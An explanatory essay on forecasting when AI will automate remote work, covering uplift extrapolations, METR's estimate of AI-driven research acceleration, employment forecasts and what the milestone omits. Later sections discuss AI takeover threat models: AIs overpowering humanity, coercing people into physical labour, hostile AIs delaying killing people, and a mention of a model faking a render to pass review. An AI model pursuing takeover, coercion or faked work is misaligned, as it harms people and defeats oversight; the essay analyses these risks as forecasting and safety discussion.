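In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that AI would count as an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and would take about 21 months, until May 2028.

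Kokotajlo took the doubling time partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the part AI added was doubling every two months. He raised this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, and then to five, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. People tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them, but that wouldn't distort the doubling time if they overstated AI's contribution by the same proportion in both surveys.

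The result is fairly sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in April | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2, as METR measured for its returning programmers | 33 | May 2029 |
| Target uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

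Even the slowest of these is less than three years away. If the doubling time lengthens, as Erdil expects for revenue, the dates could be much later.

Kokotajlo was struck that his extrapolations of uplift, time horizons and revenue gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that date than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three and the trends reflect the same few models and companies.

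The calculation gives a date for automated coding, defined as the point when a company would rather lose its software engineers than lose AI. Translators, tax advisers and accounts clerks could still be better than AI at their jobs on that date.

### Automated AI research as a shortcut

All remote work could be automated months or decades after coding is, and most of the disagreement about dates is about how long this gap will be.

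Those who expect a short gap think AI will soon take over AI research as well as coding. It could then improve itself much faster than people can improve it, and learn other jobs as a by-product. For instance, automated researchers could train an accounts agent by building thousands of simulated companies full of disputed invoices, or they could invent a way for AI to learn a job from far fewer examples. Lifland and colleagues think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

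Erdil thinks automating research first is a poor shortcut to automating remote work, because a researcher's job is as messy as other remote jobs and AI therefore won't master it much earlier. He also thinks researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that many important improvements work only in very large models, so a shortage of chips could hold back even a million automated researchers. In April 2025 he put the chance of a tenfold acceleration from software alone at about 10% over the next decade. He conceded that his arguments were "not very strong".

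The best evidence so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's progress on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If 80% of the extra 0.9 is due to AI, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times what it was.

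This counts against Erdil's view, because he did not expect algorithmic progress to accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy, which it has not done. But 1.7 times is far below ten times, and the estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

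Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that even a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. She now works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. AI improves through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress has **tripled**.
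2. Better algorithms depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives both equal weight, progress is the square root of their product. With no extra computing power, tripling progress requires **nine times** as much work.
3. Researchers find the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more work. That brings her estimate to about **ten times**.

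Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. But the reasoning magnifies any error in the starting point. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. With the same assumptions, the first two steps turn an acceleration of 1.3 into a roughly 2.6-fold increase in work, and an acceleration of 3 into a 25-fold increase.

The equal weighting in the second step may also be too generous. One reader discussing Kwa's estimate of Anthropic's productivity described a stricter case, in which researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work that AI can't speed up. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, but they would get only twice as much done. A tenfold increase would require AI to speed up most of the other work too.

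Lifland and colleagues updated their forecasts by running their model with many assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. Half of the remaining runs produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. However, these runs were unusual, since fewer than 4% of the original runs had such a large speed-up even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive on the team. The team's simpler extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

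Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Before METR's assessment came out, Redwood Research put the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%.

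METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That would be strong evidence against Erdil's argument about chips, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement on trust. Wiblin suggests that a company might replace its entire research staff with AI and only double its rate of progress, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

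Even if research keeps accelerating, it may not help equally with every remote job. AI learns fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check immediately, and METR's measure covers mostly such tasks. The clerk's manager, by contrast, may not find out for months whether paying a small supplier early was wise. Simulated suppliers could give quicker feedback, but only if they behave like real ones, and checking that requires records of real suppliers' behavior.

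AI still does much worse on messy work than on clean work. AA-Briefcase, a test released in mid-2026, gives AI a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and colleagues who want different things. The leading model, Fable, met every requirement on only about 3% of the tasks. Wiblin points out that no test shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Its direction matters more to when remote work will be automated than another doubling in coding speed would, because automated research will bring that date forward only if its gains carry over to messy jobs.

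### Forecasts of employment

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do differ greatly from forecasts of how many people will have jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had workers evaluate AI's performance on thousands of labour-market tasks. On text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, though only to a minimally sufficient standard.

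Economists expect employment to change much more slowly. In a survey by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and his colleagues, economists expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall only from 62% to 55% by 2050, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030.

Both forecasts can be right, because employers take time to replace people and many of those they replace find other work. Suppose AI becomes able to do every fully remote job in 2030. Of every 1,000 workers, 310 have such jobs, and employers eliminate a twentieth of the original 310 each year. By 2040, 155 of the 1,000 have lost their jobs. If 93 of them have found other work, 31 are still looking and 31 have stopped looking, employment has fallen by about 6%.

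The share of adults who are working or looking for work would fall by even less, from 62% to about 60%, because people looking for a job still count. In this example, AI reached the milestone ten years earlier, but the measure in the economists' forecast has hardly moved.

Slow adoption doesn't explain all of the difference. Forecasters such as Kokotajlo expect that once AI surpasses people at nearly everything, it will build robots and transform the economy within a few years. If employers eliminated a fifth of the original remote jobs each year instead of a twentieth, all 310 workers would lose their jobs by 2035. If the same proportions of them found other work or gave up looking, employment would fall by about 12% in five years.

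## What the milestone leaves out

If AI could do every fully remote job in the US, at least two thirds of jobs would still include work that someone has to do in person. People would also keep some of the remote jobs, because the law required a human or customers insisted on one.

| Work that would remain | Example | Why people would still do it | Would the reason weaken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Clearing a drain under an old house | Robots can't do it, or cost more than a plumber | Yes, as robots improve and get cheaper |
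| Care work | Turning a hospice patient in bed and keeping them company | It takes both careful hands and human company | Partly, because robots could take over the lifting |
| Jobs that mix screen and site | Inspecting a building, then writing the report | Somebody has to go there | Yes, and sometimes without robots |
| Work reserved by law | Signing the drawings for a bridge | The law requires a licensed person who can be held responsible | Only if legislators change the rules |
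| Services where customers want a person | Therapy, or a memoir | Customers value who does the work as well as the result | Uncertain |

Robots would probably take over manual work at very different times in different places. Suppose a cleaning robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of maintenance a year, or $30,000 a year in total. If it cleans as well as a person, it is worth buying where a cleaner costs $35,000 a year but not where one costs $5,000. Small trades could be the last to be automated. If adapting a robot to a new trade costs $20 million, that is $10 for each of two million cleaners but $100,000 for each of 200 violin makers.

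**Jobs that mix remote and on-site work** fall outside the milestone, but reaching it would still affect them. Suppose ten building inspectors each spend two days a week on site and three writing reports. If AI writes the reports and the number of inspections stays the same, four inspectors can do all the site visits. The other six could lose their jobs even though AI can't do any inspector's whole job. A job can also become fully remote without robots. For example, a clerk whose only on-site task is banking cash can work remotely once all customers pay by card.

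A structural engineer may work entirely on a computer and still have a job that is **reserved by law**. If AI could do all the calculations and drawings to the required standard, the job would be automatable, but the engineer would keep it because the law requires a signature from someone who can lose a licence. Legislators might eventually accept a well-insured company in place of the licensed engineer. They are less likely to let AI replace judges, since many people would object to being sentenced by a machine however good its judgements were.

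**Customers who want a person** make it harder for AI to do some jobs and harder to test whether it can. Suppose AI therapy works as well as a human therapist's when clients don't know which they are getting, but a third of clients leave once they learn their therapist is an AI. AI can do the job if testers compare treatment results blind, but it might not if they count how many clients stay. A blind test would also mean deceiving people in distress. It would be better to tell clients and report treatment results separately from the number who stay.

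Price will affect how long people keep preferring humans for some work. According to a guess in one informal review of jobs likely to resist automation, AI could take 80% to 90% of requests for therapy, at 2% to 20% of the human price. Some people would still pay for a human therapist, perhaps as a luxury. The preference should last longer for memoirs, because their readers want to know what happened to somebody, and an AI has no such life to describe.

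### Famous proofs and an unfinished ring

The milestone is also a poor measure of how good AI is at its best. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, first stated in 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

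*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that all the steps were valid. OpenAI's models had already settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May and the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September. In October the company released 706 significant results at once.

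Few people expected this so soon. Forecasters with excellent records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050.

The best published score on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%, so even the top-scoring AI fell short of professional quality on most projects. In one of those projects, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone replaced by a marquise-cut one. The Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's design much better than earlier models' attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded.

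Fable 5's score is some months older than the proof, but newer models also fell short on Epoch AI's staff tasks.

One reason for the gap is that a computer can check a proof. If an AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving something on each independent attempt, 5,000 attempts give it a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and the proof-checker will find it. But an accounts clerk can pay an invoice only once, and no program can reliably pick the best of 5,000 replies to an annoyed supplier. Making many attempts can therefore be useless for bookkeeping.

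Jobs also take longer than individual problems. In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that agents were surpassing experts on one-off tasks but doing worse on long, open-ended projects. She put this down to the agents' weaknesses in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory.

Even a mathematician's job involves more than proving theorems. Mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require new ideas useful elsewhere. Alpöge published no ordinary paper in English, and Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains such ideas. People will need months more work to understand why the hypothesis, now proved, is true.

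### Kokotajlo's four events

In the discussion that followed the 2023 dialogue, a reader asked Kokotajlo how much of the economy AI would have automated by the time it could overpower humanity. The reader had noticed people taking it for granted that AI would be able to do 99% of all tasks before it killed everyone. Kokotajlo replied with four events, in the order he thought most likely:

1. **Remote tasks automatable.** AI can do 99% of the remote tasks that people did in 2023.
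2. **Able to overpower humanity.** AI could defeat people if it tried, whether or not it does.
3. **All tasks automatable.** AI can do 99% of all 2023 tasks, including physical ones.
4. **All tasks automated.** AI actually does 99% of them.

He reasoned that overpowering humanity would probably require a general-purpose agent capable of difficult, original research, and that any such agent could also do remote tasks. He thought overpowering humanity probably would not require the sophisticated robots needed for every physical task. His best guess was that AI would become able to automate remote work, overpower humanity, and automate all other work within the same year, possibly the same month.

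He expected actual automation to take longer because there would not be enough computing power to replace everyone at once, employers would not dismiss people immediately, and factories would have to build the robots. He made an exception for AI research, which he thought would be automated about a day after it could be, unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Another participant called this wildly optimistic and argued that even willing businesses would need about six months to comply with the law, and more probably a decade to change over. The reply was that AI companies would already have handed much of their research to AI by the time it could do 99% of it.

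### Power before remote work

Kokotajlo's order depends on the assumption that an AI able to do original research can do nearly every other remote task. Cotra gave a reason to doubt this in the dialogue. She expected AI to be much worse than people at learning unfamiliar skills, but thought it could greatly speed up AI research if developers trained it directly for that work. She considered focusing on when AI would replace machine-learning engineers, because she expected very fast progress after that.

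The Riemann proof supports her view, since AI has now made major discoveries but still fails at ordinary design work. It is weaker evidence about research in general, because most research is harder to check than a proof and because Alpöge worked on this proof with Claude.

Great power might not require much research either. An AI that could break into nearly any computer system could do enormous harm even if it couldn't do other remote work, such as animating an advertisement. People could also use AI to take power for themselves. Kokotajlo told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that one to five companies might each run millions of copies of their one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything, and whoever controlled them would not need other people.

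### Power and the physical economy

The opposite objection is that AI could not safely get rid of people until it could run the physical economy. An AI that killed everyone before then would soon lose the electricity it runs on. Cotra calls an AI population that has reached this stage "self-sufficient", meaning that if every human suddenly died, the AIs could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would need robots to repair power stations and data centres, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips.

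AI's need for human physical labour is a stronger reason to doubt that it would wipe out humanity than to doubt that it would take control. Cotra thinks AI might rule the world while still depending on people for important physical work, and might persuade or force them to do it. Kokotajlo also thought that a group of hostile AIs might well wait to kill people until it no longer needed them. "Able to overpower humanity" therefore covers both taking control and surviving without human labour, two abilities that could arrive years apart.

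In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it might never happen. Their disagreement, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, is partly about how capable humanoid robots are and about tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down.

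Cotra has since set out her own sequence in Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI research to reach adequacy, when AI can just about keep the research going without people, within a couple of years. Parity would follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. AI that good could probably learn to operate robots, mines and chip factories from far fewer examples than today's AI needs, so most of the remaining work would be building the machines and installing the AI. She thinks that by the time people were also useless for producing chips and power, every country would depend on an automated military and AI could take over trivially.

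This sequence is compatible with Kokotajlo's because it gives a point by which takeover would be easy, which may come after takeover first becomes possible. But it spreads the events over several years, whereas he had placed them within one. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, also allows more time, with AGI arriving in 2027 and, in one ending, AI taking over by 2030.

### Whether the milestone is a useful warning

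The milestone can warn of danger only if it comes before the danger. Habryka, who hosted the dialogue, called the milestone and a second question about energy use "very far from a perfect operationalization of AI risk". He suspected that the events in both questions would come later than what most people have in mind when they talk about AI timelines. He chose the questions because they would still bring out most of the disagreement between the three forecasters.

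At least one dangerous ability has arrived before AI can automate remote work. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. A government that waited for remote work to be automated before worrying about AI hacking would have waited too long. Automated AI research could be a worse case of the same problem, since it might soon lead to many other dangerous abilities.

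Some people think the warning has already come from mathematics. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into a computer to do it. After Alpöge's announcement, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

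Williams suggests instead that the ability to prove such theorems may not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so the same AI might struggle to plan a wedding. It is too early to tell who is right, but the machines that mastered chess could do little else, which is a reason for caution.

The remote-work milestone is much less likely to give a false alarm of this kind because it covers so many different jobs. A developer can aim a model at one famous problem or train it on a public benchmark, but preparing it for a random sample of all the remote jobs that people held in 2022 is far harder. An AI successfully prepared for all of them would be able to do the work anyway. Time on the job also exposes shortcuts. A hurried judge might accept GPT-5.5's faked bathroom render, but a builder who had to work from the 3D model would not.

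Today's benchmarks of paid work don't offer the same protection, because they test separate tasks. So the milestone is useful for confirming that AI has become generally capable, even if narrower tests are better for spotting particular dangers early.

The milestone is also slow to test because it is so thorough. Under the model definition proposed earlier, the AI has up to three months of set-up in each job and then has to do the job for six months. If Kokotajlo was right in 2023 that AI would be able to overpower humanity within a year of mastering remote work, and perhaps within a month, it could gain that ability before the testers had finished. Anyone relying on the milestone for a warning would have to act on partial results, such as AI holding down half of the jobs in the sample, and would still need separate tests for hacking and automated AI research.
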